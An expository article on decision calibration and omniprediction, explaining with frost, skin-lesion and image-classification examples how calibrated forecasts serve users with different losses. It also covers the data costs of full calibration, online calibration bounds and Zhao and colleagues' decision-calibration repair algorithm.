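# Decision calibration and omniprediction: forecasts for users whose choices the forecaster does not know

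## Forecasts, losses and what calibration promises a user

Decision calibration and omniprediction are standards for judging probability forecasts by how well people fare when they act on them. Both grew out of machine-learning theory in the early 2020s. They address situations where many people use one forecaster's probabilities and the forecaster knows little about what those people stand to lose. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced decision calibration, describes a company that sells a model for recognising skin diseases from photographs. The clinics that buy it offer different treatments and face different risks, and a single clinic's stakes change whenever a new treatment becomes available. A weather service is in the same position, as is a language model that tells thousands of users how likely something is.

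An *outcome* is what happens. In this section, it is always whether an event happens, written 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A *forecast* is a probability that the event happens. A *predictor* is a function that turns the *features* of a case (a photograph, this evening's cloud cover) into a forecast. A *user* receives the forecast and chooses an *action*, and the user's *loss function* gives a number for how bad each action is under each outcome.

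### Three users of one frost forecast

A standard example in meteorology is the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Suppose a gardener hears a probability of frost every evening. Covering her beds costs 2, and frost costs her 10 if the beds are uncovered but does no harm if they are covered. If the probability of frost is p, covering the beds costs 2 and leaving them open costs 10p on average, so she should cover them when p is above 0.2, the ratio of the cost of covering to the loss it prevents. This choice is her *best response*, the action with the lowest expected loss if she takes the forecast as the true probability.

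Her neighbours also stand to lose 10 to a frost. The owner of a nursery can protect his plants for 0.5 by closing some vents, so his threshold is 0.05. The owner of a vineyard has to hire a helicopter to stir the air, which costs 6, so her threshold is 0.6. At a forecast of 0.3, the gardener and the nursery owner protect their plants and the vineyard owner does not. Each makes the right choice for their own losses. No single "frost warning" could have told all three what to do, which is why it makes sense to issue a probability. The rule of acting once the forecast reaches one's threshold is still in everyday use. The tests of *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, use the share of simulated futures in which rain exceeds a given rate as the forecast, and have each user act once it reaches their threshold.

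If frost comes on only one in ten of the nights when the forecaster gives 0.3, the gardener pays 2 to cover her beds when doing nothing would have cost her 1 on average. The nursery owner is still right to pay his 0.5, and the vineyard owner is still right to do nothing, because each would make the same choice at 0.1. The error wastes money only for users whose thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

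The vineyard owner's problem is her budget, since she expected to lose 3 a night and lost 1. The error was in her favour, but if the forecast had been 0.1 and the frequency 0.3, she would have set aside only a third of the money she needed. The gardener expected to pay 2 and paid 2, so nothing in her accounts shows that she is overpaying. A bad forecast can therefore lead a user to the wrong action or the wrong budget, and either can happen without the other.

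### Calibration and its two guarantees

The *true conditional probability*, the actual chance of the event given the features of the case, would suit every user as a forecast. Users who best respond to it do as well as anyone could with those features, whatever their losses. But forecasters never observe this probability, only the outcome, such as frost or no frost. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, add that a poor score does not show how far a forecast is from the true probability. Large errors can occur because the outcome really is close to a coin flip, or because it follows a regular pattern that is too intricate for the forecaster's models.

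*Calibration* asks for less. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v that it gives, the event happens with frequency v among the cases that receive v. In symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v, where x stands for the features, p(x) for the forecast and y for the outcome. On the days with a 60% forecast of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Another calibrated predictor may give 30% for one of those same days without contradiction, because it averages over a different collection of days. (With more than two possible outcomes v becomes a whole list of probabilities, and the demand becomes far more expensive to meet.)

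A user of a calibrated predictor gets two guarantees, which Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call "no surprises" and "no regrets":

- **No surprises.** The average loss that the user works out from the forecasts is the average loss that the user incurs.
- **No regrets.** No other rule for turning forecasts into actions, even one chosen with hindsight, has a lower average loss than the best response.

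Both hold for every loss function. Among cases with forecast v, the event happens with frequency v, so an action a has an average loss of v·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − v)·ℓ(a, 0), where ℓ(a, y) is the user's loss from action a under outcome y. The user computes the same figure from the forecast, so the loss they expect matches the average loss whichever action they take. The best response is the action that minimizes this figure. Any other rule that uses only the forecast must also choose an action for each forecast value, so it cannot achieve a lower average loss. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives essentially this argument in a few lines of algebra.

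Conversely, if no user, with any loss function, could gain by remapping the forecasts, the predictor must be calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues credit this characterisation to Foster and Vohra's 1998 work. Gopalan and Hu prove it with a single user, who names a number between 0 and 1 and whose loss is the squared distance from that number to the outcome. This user's best response is to repeat the forecast. If the true frequency in pile v is w, naming w instead of v would reduce the average loss in that pile by (v − w)². So if this user cannot gain by remapping, v must equal w in every pile.

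The guarantees have two limits. First, they hold on average over cases, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading them as promises about any individual decision. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but badly wrong for patients with one unusual medical history, who are too few to noticeably affect the overall figures. Second, the guarantees compare the user's best response only with decision rules that use only the forecast. A gardener who also sees a clear sky may well do better than she would by choosing the best response to the forecast alone.

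### Why calibration alone is not enough

If frost occurs on 18 of 100 nights, a *base-rate forecaster* gives 0.18 every night. All the nights fall in one pile, where the frequency of frost is 0.18, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But they are nearly worthless, because each user makes the same choice every night. The gardener never covers her beds, the vineyard owner never calls the helicopter, and the nursery owner always closes his vents. They could have made the same choices using the frost rate from an almanac.

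A better-informed forecaster gives a probability of frost of 0.8 on twenty of the nights and 0.025 on the other eighty. Frost comes on sixteen of the twenty and two of the eighty, so these forecasts are also calibrated. The table shows each user's total loss over the hundred nights when the user best responds to the forecasts. For comparison, it includes a perfect forecaster, who gives 1 before every frost and 0 otherwise.

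| User | Threshold | Base-rate forecasts | Better-informed forecasts | Perfect forecasts | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 0.05 | 50 | 30 | 9 | 49% |
| Gardener | 0.2 | 180 | 60 | 36 | 83% |
| Vineyard | 0.6 | 180 | 140 | 108 | 56% |

Meteorologists call the last column the *relative economic value* of the forecasts. They usually compute it as *GenCast* and *MW-Nowcast* do, by trying every available probability threshold on the forecasts and keeping the one that serves each user best. This assumes users have already corrected the forecasts for themselves, so the computed value may not reflect an error like the one that cost the gardener 1 a night. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather-dependent decisions, objects that the measure also ignores whether the costs a user expects match the costs incurred.

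The base-rate forecasts lack *sharpness*. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a maxim that most of the field has since adopted. The paper describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events. Sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, and for a yes/no event it is measured by how much they vary from case to case. The base-rate forecasts have zero sharpness. The better-informed forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.31, about 81% of the standard deviation of the outcomes. For *Radar Maxima* (2025), a system for predicting heavy rain, this ratio declines from 80% to 60% as the forecasts reach further ahead, while for the raw weather model behind it the ratio declines from just under 60% to between 30% and 40%.

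Sharpness is easy to achieve without calibration, since anyone can announce 0 or 1 at random every night. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that, among calibrated forecasts, minimising loss is the same as maximising sharpness. For example, the average squared error of calibrated forecasts is the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.148 for the base-rate forecaster and 0.052 for the better-informed one.

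However, the measure of sharpness has to match the loss, and users differ in which variation in the forecasts they can use. A calibrated forecaster who gives 0.02 on half the nights and 0.34 on the other half saves the nursery owner 15 of his 50 and the vineyard owner nothing. Forecasts get sharper when they use more information, as *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) illustrates by comparing a forecaster who uses only long-run averages with an idealised one who makes full use of current weather data. Both are calibrated, and they differ only in what they condition on.

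### Proper losses: scoring a forecaster as a user would

One can score the forecaster directly, without tracking users, by using a loss that depends on the forecast p and the outcome y. Such a loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The squared error (p − y)², known as the Brier score, is proper. When the true probability is q, its expected value is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. When the true probability of frost is 0.3, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4p, so the forecaster minimizes it by reporting a zero chance of frost.

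Any user who best responds to a forecast defines a proper loss for the forecaster, namely the loss the user incurs by acting on that forecast. Given a forecast p, the gardener loses 2 if p is above 0.2, and otherwise loses 10 on a night of frost and 0 on a night without. If the true probability of frost is 0.1, an honest report gives an expected loss of 1 and a report of 0.3 gives a loss of 2. A report of 0.15 also gives an expected loss of 1, because it leaves her action unchanged, so her loss is proper but does not penalize every small error.

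Every user's loss is proper, because a user who hears q takes the action with the lowest expected loss when the probability is q, and a false report can only lead to an action whose expected loss is as high or higher. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves this and a partial converse, that every proper loss whose expected value under honest reporting consists of straight-line pieces is the loss of some user. The gardener's loss has two such pieces, which meet at her threshold, and theorists call losses of this type V-shaped. A forecaster who wants to serve all users can therefore consider all proper losses and ignore the users' actions.

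Training a forecast on a single proper loss implicitly assumes a particular mix of users. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a result that goes back to Murphy in 1969: a forecast's improvement in Brier score over the base rate equals its value to all cost-loss users together, provided that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To see why, let p be the forecast, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose each user loses 1 from an unprotected event. A user with threshold c spends c on protection if p is above c and loses y otherwise. Averaging over all c gives p²/2 + (1 − p)y, which equals (p − y)²/2 + y/2. The forecast doesn't affect the last term, and the rest is half the Brier score. Minimising squared error therefore serves a population in which helicopters costing 60% of the loss are as common as vents costing 5%, which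 may not match the real users.

### Regret

*Regret* is how much more a user lost than they would have under the best alternative in a comparison set, which must be stated for the figure to mean much. On the nights with the bad 0.3 forecast, the gardener's regret is 1 per night relative to leaving the beds open. Kleinberg and colleagues use the base-rate forecaster as the comparison. They define regret as the user's total loss over T rounds minus what the user would have lost by best responding to the base rate, and they call it low if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round approaches zero. Regret can also be negative, as in the table, where it is −120 for the gardener who follows the better-informed forecasts.

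Calibration's no-regrets guarantee holds against a much harder comparison, the best of all rules that map forecasts to actions. Acting on the base rate every night is one such rule. So is any rule of the form "wherever you covered the beds, leave them open instead", and regret against the best rule of that form is called *swap regret*. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) traces the connection to Foster and Vohra's 1997 work on repeated decisions, in which users who best respond to calibrated forecasts have vanishing swap regret.

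The forecaster did not need to know anyone's losses for any of this, which is why calibration is so attractive for a yes/no event. But the skin-disease model has to assign probabilities to many diagnoses, and no real predictor is exactly calibrated, even for frost. So what should a forecaster guarantee when it does not know its users' losses?

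## Full calibration, and its cost when there are many outcomes

For a yes/no event, calibration protects every user at once. The definition carries over to events with several possible outcomes, such as the diagnosis of a skin lesion. The forecast is now a list of probabilities q = (q₁, …, q_d), one for each of d outcomes, which add up to 1. A predictor has *full calibration* if, among all the cases that receive the list q, outcome 1 occurs with frequency q₁, outcome 2 with frequency q₂, and so on down the list. (Other names for this are distribution calibration and canonical calibration.)

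### The case for full calibration

Under full calibration, both guarantees from the yes/no case, no surprises and no regrets, still hold for the same reason as before. Among the cases with forecast q, an action a has an average loss of q₁·ℓ(a, 1) + … + q_d·ℓ(a, d), which the user can compute from the forecast, however many actions there are. Zhao and colleagues also prove the converse, that a predictor must be fully calibrated if users with every possible loss function and every decision rule can compute their average losses correctly from its forecasts.

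Nothing weaker than full calibration is enough. Suppose that in the cases where the forecast is q, the outcomes occur with frequencies w. A user may have an action that loses 1 on each outcome the forecast puts too low and gains 1 on each outcome it puts too high. The loss this user expects differs from the actual average loss by |w₁ − q₁| + … + |w_d − q_d|, the total forecast error in those cases. If the user has one such action for every pattern of gains and losses, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions for ten outcomes, this can happen at every forecast. The average difference between expected and actual loss is then the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the gap between forecasts and outcome frequencies averaged over all cases. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) makes the more general point that the calibration error equals the largest discrepancy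 a bounded test of this kind can detect.

Full calibration also guarantees calibrated forecasts for any grouping of the outcomes, including groupings that nobody had in mind when the model was built. If a clinic cares only whether a lesion is cancerous, it can add up the probabilities of the cancerous diagnoses, and the sum is a calibrated forecast.

### What it costs to check

Full calibration has to hold separately for every possible forecast, and the number of possible forecasts grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If forecasts are rounded to tenths, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes/no event, 66 for three outcomes, and 8,008 for the seven diagnoses in the skin-lesion data that Zhao and colleagues used. With ten outcomes there are 92,378. Checking each of these against 100 cases would take over nine million cases, even if the cases were spread evenly, and 100 cases are only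 enough to estimate a frequency near one half to within about five percentage points. Rounding to hundredths instead would raise the number of possible forecasts for ten outcomes to about four trillion.

A predictor need not use every possible forecast. Zhao and colleagues point out that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of distinct forecasts the predictor gives, and the base-rate forecaster gives only one. But a useful predictor responds to the details of each case, so it may hardly ever give the same list of probabilities twice, and then most piles contain a single case.

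*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that even a cleverer test could not get by without filling the piles, at least when there are many outcomes. The result covers any test that looks at n forecasts and the outcomes that followed. The test must accept a perfectly calibrated predictor and reject one whose forecasts would have to move by α or more on average to become perfectly calibrated. To be right at least two thirds of the time in both cases, it needs n to be at least (c/α)^((d−1)/2), where c is a fixed constant and d is large enough.

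The proof compares two worlds. Both use the same very large set of equally common forecasts, no two of them close together and none close to certainty. In the first world, each case with forecast q gets an outcome drawn afresh with probabilities q, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the second, each forecast gets a single outcome, drawn once and repeated every time that forecast comes up. A user who knew these outcomes could predict every case, so the forecasts are badly wrong. Yet the two worlds look identical until some forecast occurs a second time. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely only when the number of cases approaches the square root of the number of forecasts, which is exponential in d.

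This bound applies to testing an existing predictor. It does not limit anyone's ability to produce a calibrated one, since always forecasting the base rates is enough. It is hard to confirm calibration when the predictor's forecasts are also informative about individual cases. The bound gives no figure for ten outcomes because c is unspecified. If all 92,378 forecasts were equally common, the first repeat would come after about 380 cases on average, so the birthday argument alone would rule out only quite small tests. The bound is important because of how it grows, by a factor of c/α for every two additional outcomes.

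### Two cheaper substitutes

In practice, people usually settle for a weaker condition than full calibration. *Confidence calibration* concerns only the outcome with the highest probability. Among the cases where that probability is 0.7, that outcome should occur 70% of the time. *Classwise calibration* concerns each outcome separately. Among the cases where the forecast gives melanoma a probability of 0.2, 20% should be melanoma, and likewise for every other diagnosis. With ten outcomes and probabilities in tenths, there are at most 10 groups of cases to check for confidence calibration and at most 110 for classwise calibration.

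The saving leaves users worse off. Suppose a model distinguishes harmless moles, warts and melanomas, and the patients fall into two equally large groups, A and B. For a doctor, ordering a biopsy adds a loss of 2 but averts a loss of 10 if the lesion is a melanoma. Her threshold for ordering one is therefore a melanoma probability of 0.2, the same as the gardener's threshold for frost.

| Group | Forecast (mole, wart, melanoma) | True frequencies | Best response | Loss she expects | Loss she incurs | Lowest possible loss |
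|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | No biopsy | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Biopsy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

The model assigns its highest probability to a mole in both groups, and that probability is exactly right in both, so confidence calibration holds. The doctor still makes the wrong choice for every patient. She expects an average loss of 1.5 but incurs 3, and the opposite choices would have given her an average loss of 1. She would have done better to ignore the model, because doing a biopsy on everyone or on no one gives an average loss of 2.

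Zhao and colleagues identify the users whom confidence calibration does protect. These users either name an outcome or say "I don't know", and they lose 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one and a fixed amount for abstaining. An example is someone who uses a model to label photographs and passes the doubtful ones to a colleague. The doctor is not such a user, because her loss depends on a diagnosis that is never the most likely one.

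Classwise calibration would have exposed the error, since 40% of the patients with a 0.1 forecast of melanoma had one. It is enough for any user whose loss turns on a single outcome. It can fail when the user cares about a combination, as Gopalan and colleagues explain with a predictor that is right about cats and right about dogs but wrong about "cat or dog". Three equally large groups of photographs are enough to produce the effect:

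| Group | Forecast (cat, dog, car, boat) | True frequencies | Forecast of an animal | True frequency of an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The forecast probability of a cat is 0.4 in groups 1 and 2, where the true frequencies are 0.5 and 0.3, so the forecast is right on average. The forecasts for the other three outcomes are also right on average. But in group 1 the errors for cats and dogs are in the same direction, so they add up when a user needs the probability of an animal. A user who should act when that probability is above 0.45 will act in all three groups and be wrong in two.

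### Forecasting round by round

So far the cases have all come from one stable population. A weather service can't assume this kind of stability, so theorists model its task as a game of T rounds. In each round, the forecaster gives a forecast while an adversary, who knows the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, picks the outcome. A guarantee that holds against this adversary holds for any weather. In this game, even producing calibrated forecasts is difficult, because nobody knows the base rates in advance.

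The forecaster has to randomise, because if she used a fixed rule, the adversary could work out each forecast beforehand and send frost only when the forecast was below 0.5. Every pile would then be off by at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that, with randomisation, the total error for yes/no outcomes (the ECE multiplied by T) need not grow faster than T^(2/3).

That rate stood for more than two decades. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient method that also achieves an exponent below 2/3. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit improved exponent, about 0.663.

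There are also limits on what any forecaster can achieve, which *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) summarises. Fair coin flips force a total error of order √T over T rounds. Qiao and Valiant raised the exponent to 0.528 in 2021 with a cleverer adversary, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to 0.54389 in 2025. A total error of T^a means an average error of T^(a−1), so each exponent determines how many rounds are needed to reach a given average error. The table leaves out the constants, so it shows only the scale.

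| Result for yes/no outcomes | Exponent | Rounds for an average error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from fair coin flips | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Limit from Qiao and Valiant | 0.528 | 17,000 |
| Limit from Dagan and colleagues | 0.54389 | 24,000 |
| Method of Dai and Fishelson | 0.66294 | 860,000 |
| Method of Foster and Vohra | 0.66667 | 1,000,000 |

Some of this difficulty comes from the way ECE sorts forecasts into piles. In Ji and Gu's example, a forecaster says 0.5 every time and half the outcomes are 1, so the ECE is zero. If she adds a different, tiny amount to each forecast, every round becomes its own pile and the ECE jumps to about 0.5, though the forecasts have hardly changed. *Smooth calibration error* avoids the jump by letting errors at neighbouring forecasts offset one another. Ji and Gu prove that the best possible total for this measure is of order √T, which existing methods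 achieve. The measure suits users who respond gradually to a forecast, but not the gardener, who covers her beds at 0.201 and leaves them open at 0.199.

### Many outcomes, round by round

With d outcomes, the classical methods lay a grid over all possible forecasts and learn which grid points to use. Reaching an average error of ε this way takes about (1/ε)^d rounds, up to a constant in the exponent, so doubling the number of outcomes squares the number of rounds. Researchers had conjectured that exponential growth in d was unavoidable. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) refuted this with a method that needs roughly d^(1/ε²) rounds, which is a power of d for any fixed ε.

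Peng's method keeps about log(d)/ε² sub-forecasters and picks one at random each round. Each sub-forecaster predicts using the outcome frequencies in a recent window, and the windows range from very long to very short. If the frequencies in a long window keep shifting, they are a poor guide to what comes next, but the shorter stretches inside that window must have lower entropy (be more predictable), on average, than the whole. Entropy starts no higher than log d and cannot fall below zero, so it cannot keep falling at every level, and most of the sub-forecasters must therefore do well.

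Fishelson and Mohri cut the requirement to d^(C/ε) rounds in October 2026, where C is a constant. After each round, their method stores a weighted average of the past outcomes, with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from the newest to the oldest. It then announces a probability distribution over the stored averages, weighted in the same way. The main result is for a forecaster scored on this whole distribution, but a forecaster who has to draw a single forecast from it gets the same rates in expectation.

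The number of rounds these methods need grows polynomially in d, but it is still enormous. With ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, Peng's method has about 230 sub-forecasters, each with windows 10,000 times shorter than the one before, so the longest window covers about 10⁹²⁰ rounds. Fishelson and Mohri prove an average error of at most 18γ/log T, where γ depends on the kind of forecast and grows no faster than log d. Even if γ were 1, an error of 0.1 would be guaranteed only after e¹⁸⁰ rounds, a number with 79 digits, and halving the guaranteed error squares the number of rounds. The old grid methods need around 10¹⁰ rounds, so they have the better guarantee for a problem this small. The newer methods may do much better than their guarantees on ordinary data, but a user who wants a guarantee can't rely on that.

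Peng shows that any method needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this by proving that, once there are enough outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε. The proof shows that a good enough calibration method would give users lower swap regret than is possible. However, the power is only 1/6, and (1/ε)^(1/6) is barely above 2 when ε is 0.01. The result rules out a method that is fast in both d and 1/ε, but it gives almost no information about how many rounds ten outcomes require. Known methods still need vastly more rounds than these lower bounds.

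All these rates are for forecasts that must serve every kind of user, including the one with 1,024 actions. Fishelson and Mohri note that researchers have obtained better rates by assuming, for example, that users respond smoothly to the forecast or that each has only a limited number of actions.

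## Decision calibration for users with few actions

Full calibration requires a lot of data because it has to protect users with a huge number of actions, such as the one who needed 1,024 actions to be exposed to every possible error in a ten-outcome forecast. Most people have far fewer options. A doctor looking at a skin lesion may only have to decide whether to order a biopsy, and she can ignore any error that changes neither that choice nor the loss she should expect from it. Zhao and colleagues used this observation to define decision calibration, a condition that a forecaster can check and achieve with a manageable amount of data as long as users choose among a limited number of actions.

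### The definition

The forecaster first picks a class of loss functions to serve. Each loss in the class comes with a decision rule, the best response of a user who has that loss. A predictor p is *decision calibrated* for the class if

E[ℓ(δ(p(x)), ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(p(x)), y)]

for every loss ℓ in the class and every rule δ that is the best-response rule for some loss in the class with the same set of actions. Here y is the real outcome, and ŷ is a simulated one, which takes each value with the probability that the forecast gives it. The left side is the average loss that a user would calculate from the forecasts, and the right side is the average loss that the user would actually incur.

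The loss and the rule may come from different users, and the definition would be much weaker if they had to come from the same one. On the nights with the bad 0.3 forecast, frost came only one night in ten. The gardener expected to lose 2 and did, so a test of her loss with her own rule would find nothing wrong. If she had followed the vineyard owner's rule and taken no precautions at 0.3, the forecast would have led her to expect a loss of 3, but she would have lost 1. This mismatch violates decision calibration, and it shows that she would lose less on those nights by leaving her beds uncovered. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, distinguish decision calibration from a weaker condition called decision outcome indistinguishability, which tests each loss only with its own best response.

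### What a user gets from it

Decision calibration gives weaker versions of the "no regrets" and "no surprises" guarantees. Take a user with loss ℓ and best response δ_ℓ, and let δ′ be the best response of any other user in the class with the same actions. Measured by the first user's loss,

real loss of δ_ℓ = simulated loss of δ_ℓ ≤ simulated loss of δ′ = real loss of δ′.

Both equalities are instances of the definition. The inequality holds because δ_ℓ picks the action with the lowest simulated loss in every single case. So no user can do better by acting as if they had someone else's losses. (The conference version of the paper, in which Zhao and colleagues made some changes, calls this property "Bayes decision optimality" instead of "no regret".)

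Under full calibration, the comparison included every rule for turning forecasts into actions. Under decision calibration, it includes only rules that are best for some user in the class. For example, a doctor might order biopsies when the forecast probability of melanoma is between 0.2 and 0.4, but not when it is higher. That rule isn't best for any two-action loss, so this argument doesn't cover it.

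The "no surprises" guarantee, which Zhao and colleagues call accurate loss estimation, is the first equality in the chain. It is especially useful when outcomes arrive late or never, as they do for a hospital that loses touch with many of its patients. The hospital can work out its average loss from the forecasts, without waiting for diagnoses, and set its budget accordingly. In practice, the forecaster would advertise the class of losses, and each user would check whether their loss belongs to it.

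### Familiar kinds of calibration as special cases

The class of users determines how strict decision calibration is. Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence calibration, classwise calibration and full calibration are each decision calibration for a particular class of users.

Confidence calibration is decision calibration for users who may answer "I don't know". They lose 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed β, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. If the most likely outcome has probability u, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − u, so the best response is to name it when u is above 1 − β and to abstain otherwise.

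Abstaining gives a loss of β whatever the outcome, so the simulated and real losses can differ only where the user gives an answer. Decision calibration therefore requires, for every β, that the average of u equals the share of right answers among cases with u above 1 − β. If this holds at two nearby cutoffs, it also holds for the cases between them, so the share of right answers must equal u at every level of u, which is confidence calibration.

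The model from the example with moles, warts and melanomas passes this test. A user with β = 0.45 answers only when u is above 0.55, so he abstains in group A, where u is 0.5, and says "mole" in group B, where u is 0.6. His expected and actual average losses are both 0.425, even though the same forecasts mislead the doctor about every patient.

Classwise calibration serves users who test for one outcome. A screening clinic might declare a lesion to be melanoma, declare that it isn't, or refer the patient to a specialist. Suppose the clinic loses 1 for a referral, 2 for a false alarm and 5 for a missed melanoma. It does best to declare a melanoma above a probability of 0.5, rule one out below 0.2 and refer the patient in between. In group A, where the forecast is 0.1, it rules out melanoma and expects to lose 0.5 per patient. But 40% of these patients have a melanoma, so it loses 2 per patient.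 For such a clinic, the simulated and real losses can differ only through errors in the melanoma forecast above the upper cutoff or below the lower one. Different losses move the cutoffs, so serving all such clinics requires the melanoma forecast to be right at every level, and likewise for every other outcome.

Full calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for the class of all losses. The proof uses a user whose action is to state a probability for each outcome, and whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability stated for the outcome that occurs. This user's best response is to repeat the forecast. Each distinct forecast therefore leads to a different action, and an error at any forecast can be detected using another loss in the class.

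| Condition | Users it serves | Cases over which the forecast must be right on average |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Those who name an outcome or say "I don't know" | Cases with the same highest probability |
| Classwise calibration | Those who test for a single outcome | Cases with the same probability for that outcome |
| Decision calibration for K actions | Those who choose among K actions | Cases in which a user takes the same action |
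| Full calibration | Everyone | Cases with the same forecast |

### Why K actions mean K regions

Zhao and colleagues recommend the class of all loss functions with K actions, for some moderate K. This class covers users with very strange preferences, but not users who choose among a very large number of actions.

When there are three outcomes, every forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one outcome. The expected loss of action a under forecast q is q₁·ℓ(a, 1) + q₂·ℓ(a, 2) + q₃·ℓ(a, 3). This is linear in q, so the forecasts at which two actions are equally good form a straight line across the triangle. For the doctor, the line is where the probability of melanoma is 0.2, and it separates the forecasts that lead her to order a biopsy from those that don't.

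With K actions, such lines cut the triangle into at most K regions, one for each action. With more outcomes, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape and the lines become flat surfaces, but nothing else changes. Conversely, any partition of the forecasts made by comparing K linear scores is the best-response rule of some user, whose losses are the scores with their signs reversed. So checking all users with K actions means checking all partitions of this kind.

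For each partition, the forecaster doesn't need to try every loss. Write the outcome as a list with 1 for what happened and 0 everywhere else. In each region, take the average of this list minus the forecast, and multiply it by the region's share of the cases. The result is an error vector, with one entry for each outcome. A user's simulated loss can differ from the real one only through these vectors, and the difference is greatest when the user's losses for each action point in the same direction as the error in that action's region. The worst case for a partition is therefore the sum of the lengths of its K error vectors:

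‖error in region 1‖ + … + ‖error in region K‖ ≤ ε.

(The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) A predictor that satisfies this for every partition is decision calibrated for K actions up to a tolerance ε. The tolerance is relative to the length of the longest of the user's K lists of losses. If the doctor orders no biopsy, her losses are 0 for a mole, 0 for a wart and 10 for a melanoma. This is her longest list, with length 10, so a tolerance of 0.01 would keep her average loss within 0.1 of what she expects.

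The forecaster now has to estimate averages over a few large regions instead of over every distinct forecast. Zhao and colleagues show that, with N cases and d outcomes, the error in estimating the worst violation is at most of order K^(3/2)·d/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of cases needed for an error of ε therefore grows like K³d²/ε². Doubling the outcomes from ten to twenty quadruples this number, whereas the number of possible forecasts with probabilities in multiples of one tenth rises from 92,378 to about 20 million.

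### The repair algorithm

If a predictor fails the test, the same measurements can be used to repair it. The algorithm starts with an existing predictor and a set of cases with known outcomes, and goes through these steps:

1. Find the partition with the largest total violation. If the total is no more than ε, stop.
2. In each region of that partition, calculate the average difference between the outcomes and the forecasts.
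3. Add that difference to every forecast in the region, adjusting the result if necessary so that it is still a valid list of probabilities.
4. Return to the first step with the new forecasts.

The repair applies to future patients too, because it depends only on the original forecast. A new forecast goes through the same sequence of regions and shifts.

In the doctor's example, the forecast for group A is 0.3 too high for warts and 0.3 too low for melanomas, and the forecast for group B has the opposite errors. If a partition puts both groups in the same region, their errors cancel out. Any partition that separates them, as the doctor's does, gives the largest violation:

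| Region | Average outcome minus forecast | Share of cases | Length of error vector | Forecast after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy (group A) | 0, −0.3, +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Biopsy (group B) | 0, +0.3, −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

The total violation is 0.424. After the shift, both forecasts match the true frequencies, so the doctor orders biopsies for group A and none for group B. This lowers her average loss from 3 to 1, the lowest possible. She also expects a loss of 1, so her budget is right.

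Before the repair, the forecasts misled some users more than the doctor. She expected to lose 1.5 but lost 3, and this difference divided by the length of her longest list of losses is only 0.15. Someone who bets on warts against melanomas, or the reverse, and wins or loses 1 would have bet on warts in group A and on melanomas in group B. He would have expected to gain 0.25 on average but would have lost 0.35. The difference of 0.6, divided by the length of his list of losses (√2), is 0.424.

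One repair was enough here because each region contained a single group. The example with cats, dogs, cars and boats needs more. The user in that example has a threshold of 0.45 for an animal and acts in all three groups, so the groups fall in one region and their errors cancel. But a user with a threshold of 0.6 separates group 1, where the forecast is 0.8, from the others, where it is 0.5. This partition has a violation of 0.133, the largest of any two-region partition.

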